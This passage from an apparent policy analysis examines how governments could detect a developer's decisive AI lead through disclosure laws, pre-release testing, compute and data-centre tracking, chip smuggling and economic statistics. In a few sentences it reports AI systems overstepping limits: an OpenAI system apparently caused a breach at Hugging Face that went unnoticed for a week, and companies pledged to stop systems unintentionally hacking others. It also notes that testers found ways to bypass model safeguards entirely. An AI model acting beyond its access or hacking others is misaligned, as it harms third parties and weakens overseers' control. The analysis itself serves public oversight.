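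Both laws do better on scope than the European rules, but Kwon and Casper point out a gap in each. A company must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, and neither law defines the word. A developer could let a few dozen researchers rely on a model for months and claim the use was not yet extensive.

Verification is a larger weakness. State officials receive summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent means of checking them. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, also criticizes the lack of verification and quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Illinois' SB 315 provides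 for audits from 2028, which would help most if auditors could examine internal models as well as products.

A federal bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and trained model. The department would learn far more from these than from a summary. But the bill would be enforced mainly by banning the release of models that do not comply, which would not deter a company that plans to keep a model to itself.

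Governments might learn little about a decisive lead even from an honest summary, because these laws have a different purpose. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, meaning harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company whose models had doubled the pace of its research could truthfully report a low risk of such harm. A summary that described a new ability to carry out cyberattacks would be more relevant, but that ability could also appear if AI is a general-purpose technology.

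Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosures that would bear more directly on the question. Besides test scores, they ask for the share of a company's internal computing that goes to its internal models, how long those models work without human direction, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Like the proposed measures of AI research automation, these figures would show how far a company relies on its own models. They concede that publishing the figures could reveal strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up. They therefore suggest giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence and publishing only a summary. Regulators would then have an early indicator that foreign governments and the public could see only in less detail.

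### Access before release

*Pre-deployment access* lets outside evaluators, often government bodies, run their own tests on a model before its developer releases it, so they don't have to rely on the company's description of what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues, for example, describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unpublished versions of their safeguards, and how the testers found several weaknesses, including ways to bypass the safeguards entirely.

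The American testing body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests of dangerous abilities, in coordination with the defence department and the intelligence agencies.

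OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the Commerce Department's AI centre since the Biden years. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that three more developers agreed in May to let the centre test their models in classified environments before release. In principle, that gives the centre access to nearly all the leading American companies.

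CAISI has few resources for using this access. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

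In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to draw up, by 1 August, a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they met the deadline and were about to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had not yet seen the details. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. An opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, lists what outsiders would not learn, including which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators apply, and which "trusted partners" can use models early.

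One detail that became public is that officials ask companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, as Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports. When the government gets a warning therefore depends on the company's release date. Suppose staff begin using a model on 1 January and the company releases it on 1 July. Government testers would first see it on 1 June, while a quarterly summary could reach California's emergency office by the end of March. If the model's abilities led to a decisive advantage after a year, and a response took nine months, the response would have to begin by 1 April. The summary would arrive just in time, and the tests would start two months too late. However, the summary might be too vague to justify a response, and the 30-day request would never take effect if the company didn't release the model.

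Britain's AISI also relies on agreements with companies. Its tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra show that a foreign government can examine American models closely, and NIST lists several joint exercises between AISI and the American centre. AISI has often warned the public too, by publishing many of its results. But Britain keeps this access only as long as the companies and, in practice, the American government allow it. If Washington insisted on testing each model first and used 20 of the 30 days before release, AISI would have ten days left, which is less time than METR sometimes needs for a single evaluation.

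On 29 September, after the summer's incidents, leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they promised to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intend, and to keep their systems from unintentionally hacking others. These promises are useful for safety, but a system that gave its owner a decisive advantage might pass such an audit, because it could be working as its designers intended. AP adds that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, and that companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them.

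The main channels compare as follows.

| Channel | When information arrives | Who receives it | Covers purely internal models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | When a model goes on the market, then after material changes | European regulators | Uncertain |
| EU incident reports | After a serious incident | European regulators | Yes |
| Risk summaries in California and New York | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule in California | State officials, in confidence | Yes |
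| Incident reports in California and New York | Within 15 days and 72 hours respectively | State officials | Yes |
| Public reports on new models in both states | At release | The public | No |
| White House framework | 30 days before release | US federal officials | No |
| Agreements with AISI | By arrangement, often before release | British officials, and the public if AISI publishes | Only if the company agrees |

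Governments receive summaries or accident reports about AI companies' internal models, but officials usually cannot test a model until its release. The accident reports also depend on the developer noticing what its system has done, which took OpenAI a week after the Hugging Face breach.

### What officials know and the public does not

In June 2026, administration officials told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that the officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and that the pause was to last while the government implemented Trump's executive order. The centre continued to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

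AP's statement in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is slightly too broad. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 17 July, and NIST's list also includes an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation. The public has mainly lost CAISI's assessments of American models, which matter most for judging whether an American company is pulling ahead.

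So the halt in publication did not itself deprive the administration of warning. A Semafor columnist argues that the real value of the secret framework is the head start it gives the government, particularly on cyberattack and defence, where officials would want to keep results private anyway. Some evidence suggests that officials act on what they learn. The opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire mentions the administration's export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. At least some officials evidently thought the evidence justified those controls, but outsiders cannot judge whether it did.

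The centre's weakness is a better reason to doubt that officials have good warning. With $10 million a year and no permanent head, it may miss things in a model even with full access, and its findings may not reach the people who decide. In June the White House published a national-security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but left out the centre. Two former officials told AP that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Both could happen. A shorter route to the president would speed up warnings but make them less reliable if staff learned which conclusions were unwelcome.

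The developer's own government consists of several bodies that may not share information. SB 53 permits state officials to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it, so a warning in a summary sent to an emergency office in Sacramento may not reach Washington. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped, so at least some legislators knew only what was public. The new Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, might bring the information together, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, so whatever it learns may remain classified.

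Secrecy can also make the officials' own warnings less reliable, because outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Sayash Kapoor gave AP an example from tests of AI agents that book flights. Evaluators used to check only whether the agent had made the right booking, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. If a secret test had a similar flaw, only the few people who knew how the test worked could find it. Researchers exposed the faults in public coding tests partly because anyone could inspect the tasks.

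Georgy Flerov correctly inferred a secret bomb project from the disappearance of fission research. An observer in Beijing could try the same reasoning on the American centre's missing reports, but the inference would be weak. Some officials saw the halt as a contest over who would control testing, and the government might also have wanted to hide cyber tools that would be valuable whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology. The silence is probably about equally likely in both cases.

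### Laboratories in rival states

The laws described above would not give the American government access to models that a Chinese company uses only at home, so they offer officials almost no help in judging whether that company is close to a decisive system. The White House framework covers only the top products of American developers, according to people cited by Politico. The American centre is supposed to assess foreign systems and the state of international competition, but its published work compares models that companies have released.

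CAISI's evaluations still provide a useful baseline. In the spring, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, though it also trailed the best American models.

American officials have better access to models like these than to many American ones. They can run tests without anyone's permission and remove the safeguards. But they can't start until the model is available to everyone else. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the centre published its assessment 31 days later. Other governments, companies and criminals also had access to the model during that time.

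An eight-month gap between public models may be a poor guide to the gap between the laboratories. If American companies hold back their best models for *a* months and Chinese companies hold back theirs for *b* months, the gap between internal models is

8 + *a* − *b* months

If American companies held their models back for two months and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a published American lead of eight months would mean a real lead of ten. If the Chinese companies waited six months, the real lead would be four. A state project that released nothing would not appear in the comparison, so it could be ahead without changing the published figure. The public estimate is good evidence of how fast capabilities spread through products that anyone can obtain, but much weaker evidence of who would reach a decisive system first.

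Chinese officials face the same uncertainty about American companies. They can read the companies' reports and AISI's published tests, but they lost a source when the American centre stopped assessing American models in public. This may deprive them of useful details about cyberattacks, but it may also leave them less reassured, because a government that cannot see how far ahead its rival is may assume the worst. For evidence about a foreign laboratory before reports or tests are published, either side has to rely on spies or on things that are hard to hide, such as chips and data centres.

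## Chips, data centres and spending

A company can keep a model secret much more easily than the data centre that runs it. Large data centres need permits and as much electricity as a city, and listed companies tell their investors roughly what they plan to spend. Outsiders can therefore measure the supply of compute better than almost any other part of AI development. But measuring it does little to show whether AI is a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology, because a company with a billion users and a state seeking dominance would buy the same chips, power and buildings.

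### The scale of construction

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are the largest builders. Their combined capital spending was $224 billion in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). After the companies reported results in October 2026, Fitzgerald (2026) added up their spending plans for the year in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
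|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The middle of the October range is 77% above the 2025 figure. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for that year is as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

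The largest sites now use power on the scale of a city like San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene has 824. Epoch AI expects such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. That gives New Carlisle a range of 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the three sites could be wrong.

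The growth in computing power is clearer than the ranking. Epoch AI finds that computing power at the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Why spending fits both cases

Ordinary business motives could explain all of this. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI alongside the enormous spending. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence when Amazon and Google discussed their results.

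In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus for investors as making self-improving AI research the company's core business plan. But Anthropic rents much of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a dollar Amazon spends on a data centre may support a shop's website, a bank's chatbot or an attempt to automate AI research.

Suppose that at the start of 2026 an analyst gave decisive advantage a 20% probability, and thought spending above $700 billion was 95% likely in that case and 85% likely in the diffusion case. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so plans on that scale would raise her estimate only to 22%. Spending well short of that would have lowered it to 8%, so a collapse in spending would change her estimate more than another record would.

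An observer who saw AI spending collapse would still need to know why. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. If lenders and shareholders refused to cover such a gap, data-centre construction would slow whether AI was a decisive weapon or a general-purpose technology.

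Sarma and colleagues argue that compute has predictive value because its growth follows from the economics of hardware and investors are risking their own money. Their argument is a good reason to use compute to forecast how soon more capable models will arrive, but it does not help predict whether one actor will keep those models to itself.

### From chips to capability

Even as a measure of capability, a count of chips leaves out a lot, including who uses them. Aerial images of a data centre don't show which company's models are running inside. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, for a time the largest AI data centre in the world, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as its user.

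To correct for this, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five developers used in December 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
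| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Epoch AI is almost certain that Anthropic had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025. Yet their models repeatedly overtook each other on METR's time horizons that autumn and winter, so having more compute did not reliably produce a better model.

A developer that was pulling ahead of the others might also be gathering most of the compute, but the table shows that none was at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 28% of the five developers' total, and its lead over Google DeepMind was well within the margin of error. This slightly favours the diffusion case, although a developer with much better methods would not need the most chips.

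Training a particular model takes only a small part of its developer's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development. Final training runs took 23% of this spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. A developer that uses half its compute for research and a tenth of that half for final training runs could double the compute for those runs by using another 5% of its chips.

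Training runs can also shrink while models improve. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, even though it is better at tasks such as coding. OpenAI had found better ways to do post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, reaching a given level of performance once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, it took $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

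OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but an analyst who followed only the size of its training runs could have concluded that the company was slowing down. The biggest runs did not always produce the best models. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used far more compute than most leading models but did not clearly outperform the best of them.

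Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6, but outsiders have little to check this against because public estimates for the closed models of 2026 are hard to find. Epoch AI also counts the notable models above various levels of training compute, and expects around 30 to have passed 10^26 arithmetic operations by the start of 2027. It can count only models whose compute it can estimate, so if developers publish fewer details, the count could level off while their training runs keep growing.

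*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Its yearly growth is very uncertain. The sources that Tadepalli pooled for his estimate of *r* imply that it could rise by as little as about 10% a year or more than triple each year. After two years, the same chips would do the work of 1.2 times as many at the low end and about 11 times as many at the high end. A secret method could therefore matter more than a new data centre, and it would not show up in photographs.

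Running models is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory chips manufacturers will ship through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. So even a good forecast of chip production leaves a fivefold uncertainty about how many frontier agents could run at once.

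### Chips in China

The flow of chips to China may reveal less than it seems to, even though the American and Chinese governments both treat chips as strategic goods. American export rules bar companies from selling the most advanced chips directly to Chinese customers. But as Epoch AI explains in its estimate of chip smuggling, the rules generally don't stop Chinese companies from renting these chips in other countries, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose.

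The rules also allow some direct sales. Nvidia's chief executive said the company was restarting production of its H200, an older but still powerful chip, for customers in China (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). An analyst would need delivery figures to know whether Chinese companies had gained much from this, because production alone does not show how many chips reach China.

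Illegal trade is harder to measure. Epoch AI compared customs records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, though part of it could come from differences in how the two countries classify goods. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes an importer in Southeast Asia that brought in $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, because it examined only six months of government records.

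The $3.2 billion gap is about half of one percent of what the four largest companies in the American build-out spent in those two years, but about nine times what the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute over a year (about $357 million). The comparison with the Chinese developers is rough, because a server lasts for years and these companies mostly rent their computing power.

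Developers can use chips abroad instead of importing them. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Customs records would show that servers arrived in Malaysia, but not who used them.

A follower may also need fewer chips than the leader because it can skip experiments that the leader has already done. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this by comparing the share of research compute that companies spent on final training runs, which should be higher at followers if they skip experiments. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same as OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to draw a conclusion from. If copying takes little compute, the catch-up time (the time rivals take to match a new capability) could be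 short even when the gap in chips is wide.

Export controls would make sense to Washington in either case. If AI is a decisive weapon, withholding chips could keep a rival from ever building it. If it is a general-purpose technology, withholding them could slow the growth of Chinese industry and, years later, of the Chinese army. Allowing some sales is equally ambiguous, because it might reflect doubt that AI is decisive, pressure from chip makers, or a belief that the chips on sale are too old to matter.

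Stockpiling chips is also ambiguous, because a Chinese bank that wants a chatbot and a laboratory that wants a decisive weapon should both buy early if they expect the rules to tighten. At most, these purchases show what the buyers expect of American policy. Where the chips go would be more informative. If smuggled servers stopped going to companies that sell AI services and went to a single state laboratory, that would be decent evidence of a dedicated project, though not that the project would succeed.

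### How developers divide their compute

A developer close to automating its own research has a reason to move chips from customers to its researchers, both human and AI. The *Compute Forecast* that accompanies the AI 2027 scenario projects that the leading company will use only about 20% of its compute to serve customers. It projects that the company will use 35% for experiments, 20% for generating training data, 20% for training runs and 5 to 10% for running its AI researchers.

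Some real figures exist for comparison. Epoch AI based its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending on documents OpenAI showed investors. Anthropic's prospectus gives more recent data, which Tom's Hardware combined with its own estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Developer and period | Serving paying customers | Research, training and internal use |
|---|---|---|
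| OpenAI, 2024 | About 26% | About 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Roughly half | Roughly half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% |
| *AI 2027* projection | About 20% | About 80% |

Anthropic's shift looks striking. Within a year, the share for customers fell towards the level that *AI 2027* projects for a company about to pull ahead. But OpenAI's share was about the same in 2024, when AI could do very little AI research on its own. The division of compute in a single year therefore cannot separate a company that is automating its research from one that is simply spending heavily on its next product. (OpenAI's figure for customers also leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.)

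Other figures in the prospectus support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The cost of serving customers a little more than doubled while revenue grew 14-fold, so the company could serve them with a smaller share of its compute. An analyst would suspect a retreat from the market after seeing only that falling share, but would see a thriving software business from the revenue alone.

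It would be more revealing if a company turned away paying customers to keep chips for its researchers, because it would be giving up revenue. Anthropic may be doing this to some extent. It told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, yet it used at least two-thirds of that compute for other purposes. However, any company needs to keep some chips for developing new models, or its models will soon be outdated. Rationing would be a clearer sign if it persisted while large new data centres opened. If waiting lists grew in the same months that a developer's compute doubled, the new chips would probably be going to internal work.

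The use of AI inside research teams may be an even better measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The spending started from a small base, and that growth rate cannot last long, because it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year. But it was far faster than growth in the world's supply of new AI chips, which doubles every nine months. The most useful comparison would be with customers' use of agents. If internal use kept growing much faster than customers' use, the developer would be shifting its compute towards its own research, whereas equal growth would only mean that agents were becoming more popular.

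A data centre closed to customers could be another clue. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. A developer might do this to protect a decisive system from spies, or to avoid the cost of renting computing capacity. The second reason is enough to explain the plan, given the size of the bills. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its annualised second-quarter revenue.

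### Satellites, power data and chip registries

Most of what outsiders know about individual sites comes from public records and pictures. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds data centres through announcements, news and social media, then studies satellite images and building permits. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. They can estimate it more reliably if they know which chips are inside and how many, by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one needs.

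This gives early notice of new capacity. A large data centre takes up to about two years to build, and Epoch AI already lists sites due for completion in 2028, including one in Wisconsin where Microsoft plans 2,263 megawatts. It would be hard to assemble the world's biggest chip cluster unnoticed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a study of a Huawei site at Horinger in China, so the method can also be used in countries without open records.

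*Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, estimates that the organisation's dataset covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2026. The dataset can miss smaller sites because it generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 megawatts. Judging by the power and chips that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, a site of that size could hold the equivalent of roughly 90,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, a leading model of early 2025, at between 40,000 and 100,000. So a project that needed no more compute than GPT-4.5 might fit in a site that the dataset leaves out.

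Pictures of a data centre also don't show what its chips are doing. Epoch AI notes that one data centre may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models, and that its owner may divide it among several tenants. Epoch AI's power figures are for the most a site can draw, which may be much more than it uses on a given day.

Electricity records could provide some of this information. A final training run keeps its chips busy for weeks, while experiments involve more waiting and failed jobs, and customer demand tends to fall at night. Hourly records from the utility might therefore reveal a long training run. They would be poor at revealing automated research, because thousands of AI agents writing code for the developer would draw power much as agents writing code for customers do. A developer can also fill its quiet hours with experiments, so steady power use would not show whether an intelligence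 explosion was under way.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The United States made a similar request in 2025, when it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). A complete registry would help catch smugglers and improve estimates of how much compute each country has. It would not have caught the engineers with their hard drives, because the chips they planned to use were where they should have been. To separate the two cases, a registry would have to record who was using each chip and for what, which only the developer and perhaps its cloud provider know.

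Financial documents have been more useful than any sensor for learning how AI companies divide their compute. Denain and Wu say their best source so far is the prospectus a company publishes when it sells shares to the public. But accountants design the categories in these documents for investors. Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, and it reports internal use of Claude together with research. Its figures for January to June 2026 appeared in late October, so the oldest covered compute used almost ten months earlier.

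Developers could report the split much faster and in more detail, as Charnock and colleagues proposed. Sarma and colleagues also want companies to monitor how far AI has automated their own research, and expect guesses from outside signals to be far less reliable. Cloud providers could be a second source because they know how much compute each tenant rents, but they would know less about Anthropic once it had its own data centres.

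## Economic statistics and their delays

Records of chips and data centres show what AI companies buy, but not what anyone gains from it. To measure the gains, analysts use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a given period, and labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. If AI is a general-purpose technology, productivity growth should eventually rise. But statistical agencies publish these figures late and revise them for years, and the figures vary so much from quarter to quarter that a modest rise could take a decade to confirm.

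### Following one quarter

Gianna Fenaroli (2023) explains in *Interpreting volatility in quarterly labor productivity* that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates productivity by dividing an index of output by an index of hours worked. It builds both indexes from its own surveys and other agencies' data. The output data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which also publishes GDP. Both agencies report quarterly growth as an annual rate, so a rise of 1.2% in one quarter appears as 4.9%.

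The first quarter of 2026 ended on 31 March. The first three GDP estimates below appear in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), and the fourth in its *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The productivity estimates come from BLS data published in May, June and August. The last column shows how much AI's time horizons would have grown since the middle of the quarter if they doubled every four months.

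| Date | Release | Growth at an annual rate | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 April 2026 | First GDP estimate | 2.0% | 1.5-fold |
| 7 May | First productivity estimate | 0.8% | 1.6-fold |
| 28 May | Second GDP estimate | 1.6% | 1.8-fold |
| 4 June | Second productivity estimate | 0.3% | 1.9-fold |
| 25 June | Third GDP estimate | 2.1% | 2.1-fold |
| 6 August | Third productivity estimate | 0.8% | 2.7-fold |
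| 30 September | Annual GDP update | 2.5% | 3.6-fold |
| About March 2027 | Productivity after the payroll benchmark | – | About 9-fold |

A one-year delay would mean an eightfold change. By the time officials settle the figure for a quarter, it describes an economy that used much weaker AI.

The figures can also change long after these dates. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the September GDP update covered every quarter back to the start of 2021. Each year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also corrects its monthly survey of employers against a fuller count of jobs, a step called the payroll benchmark. According to BLS' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), in March 2026 the benchmark lowered estimated hours for every quarter from spring 2024 to summer 2025, which raised productivity growth for 2024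 from 2.8% to 3.0%. The GDP update then raised it to 3.2% in a BLS release of 5 November 2026, 22 months after 2024 ended.

BLS studied its own revisions from 2000 to 2019 and found that the third estimate of quarterly productivity growth typically differed from the first by about one percentage point. In slightly under 10% of quarters, the revision turned growth into decline or the reverse. Revisions for the last quarter of 2025 were larger than usual. BEA first estimated GDP growth at 1.4%, then lowered the estimate to 0.7% and later to 0.5%. The estimate of productivity growth fell from 2.8% in March to 1.6% in May, so anyone who took the first figure as an encouraging sign of AI's effects would have seen more than two-fifths of it revised away.

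The 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lengthened the delays. BLS normally publishes its first productivity estimate within 40 days of the end of a quarter. Its estimate for July to September 2025 came out after 100 days, on 8 January 2026, which The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* (2026) counts as two months late. The shutdown also led BEA to postpone its second GDP estimate for the last quarter of 2025 from 26 February to 13 March. Horizons can grow 1.4-fold in two months, and a government that relied on these figures for warning would have had to wait for them because of a budget dispute.

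### How long a change takes to detect

Even if the figures were accurate and appeared at once, ordinary variation could hide a change. Suppose productivity growth has a known average, and AI raises it by *d* percentage points. Quarterly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of *s*. The average of *n* quarters then has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. The increase equals two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, when

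*n* = (2*s*/*d*)²

The value of *s* comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor productivity, output, and hours worked indexes, nonfarm business*, which gives 34 quarterly growth rates from spring 2017 to summer 2025. Their standard deviation is 4.3 points. It falls to 2.7 without spring 2020, when the pandemic closed many businesses, and to 2.5 without all of 2020. Three points is a reasonable round figure for a period with some smaller shocks but no pandemic.

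| Increase in annual growth | Quarters if *s* = 2.5 | Quarters if *s* = 3 | Quarters if *s* = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 100 | 144 | 296 |
| 1 point | 25 | 36 | 74 |
| 2 points | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A one-point increase would be a major success for any economic policy, since it would raise output per hour by about 10% over a decade. With nine years of data, an analyst would have only a 50% chance of detecting it, because random variation is as likely to push the result below the threshold as above it. For an 84% chance, she would need (3*s*/*d*)² quarters of data, or 81, which is more than 20 years.

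The formula is also too optimistic because it assumes that each quarter's luck is independent of the last, when good quarters tend to cluster. From April to December 2023, productivity grew at an average rate of 4.3%, compared with 1.5% in the business cycle from 2007 to 2019. With *s* at 2.5, that difference of 2.8 points was just short of two standard errors. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so the faster growth could have been attributed to AI, but growth averaged 1.6% over the next five quarters.

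A ten-point increase should be visible in a single quarter, but single-quarter figures are also the easiest to misread. Fenaroli reports that productivity rose at an annual rate of 17.3% in the spring of 2020 because hours worked fell faster than output did. She counts 43 quarters since 1947 with growth of at least 6%, about one in seven. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier gives steadier figures, and BLS found that revisions to them are less than a third as large. But a lasting change in growth takes a full year to register in these figures.

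The current figures do not settle the question. From the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by 2.2% a year, 0.7 percentage points faster than in the previous cycle. With *s* at 2.5, an increase of that size takes about 51 quarters to detect, and only 27 have passed. The average growth rate since 1947 is also 2.2%. GDP growth was a strong 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, but investment contributed to it, and a new data centre counts as investment whether or not anyone has found a good use for the AI it runs.

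### Output that the accounts miss

A decisive lead in AI would probably begin with research that companies do for their own use, which is where the national accounts are weakest. Statisticians can value what a company sells at its price, but this research has no price, so they value it at cost, mainly the salaries and equipment that went into it.

Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion a year on research, and its models then double the number of useful discoveries it makes for the same money. The accounts still record $10 billion of research. If the developer instead uses AI to make the original number of discoveries for $5 billion, the accounts show its research falling by half. Some of the missing value appears later if the discoveries lead to products that customers buy, but the value of a discovery that the developer keeps to itself may never appear.

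Free services cause a similar problem. If someone cancels a $20 subscription because a free chatbot does the job just as well, GDP falls by $20 a month even though they have lost nothing. The chatbot counts toward GDP only through things that somebody pays for, such as advertising.

Statisticians also have to separate changes in price from changes in quality. Suppose spending on an AI service rises by 10%, while the price of a given quality of answer falls by half. Customers are getting 2.2 times as much as before (1.1 ÷ 0.5). If the price index leaves out the improvement, measured real output rises by only 10%. Adjusting for quality takes time because statisticians have to judge how much better the new product is, and the product may have changed again by the time they finish.

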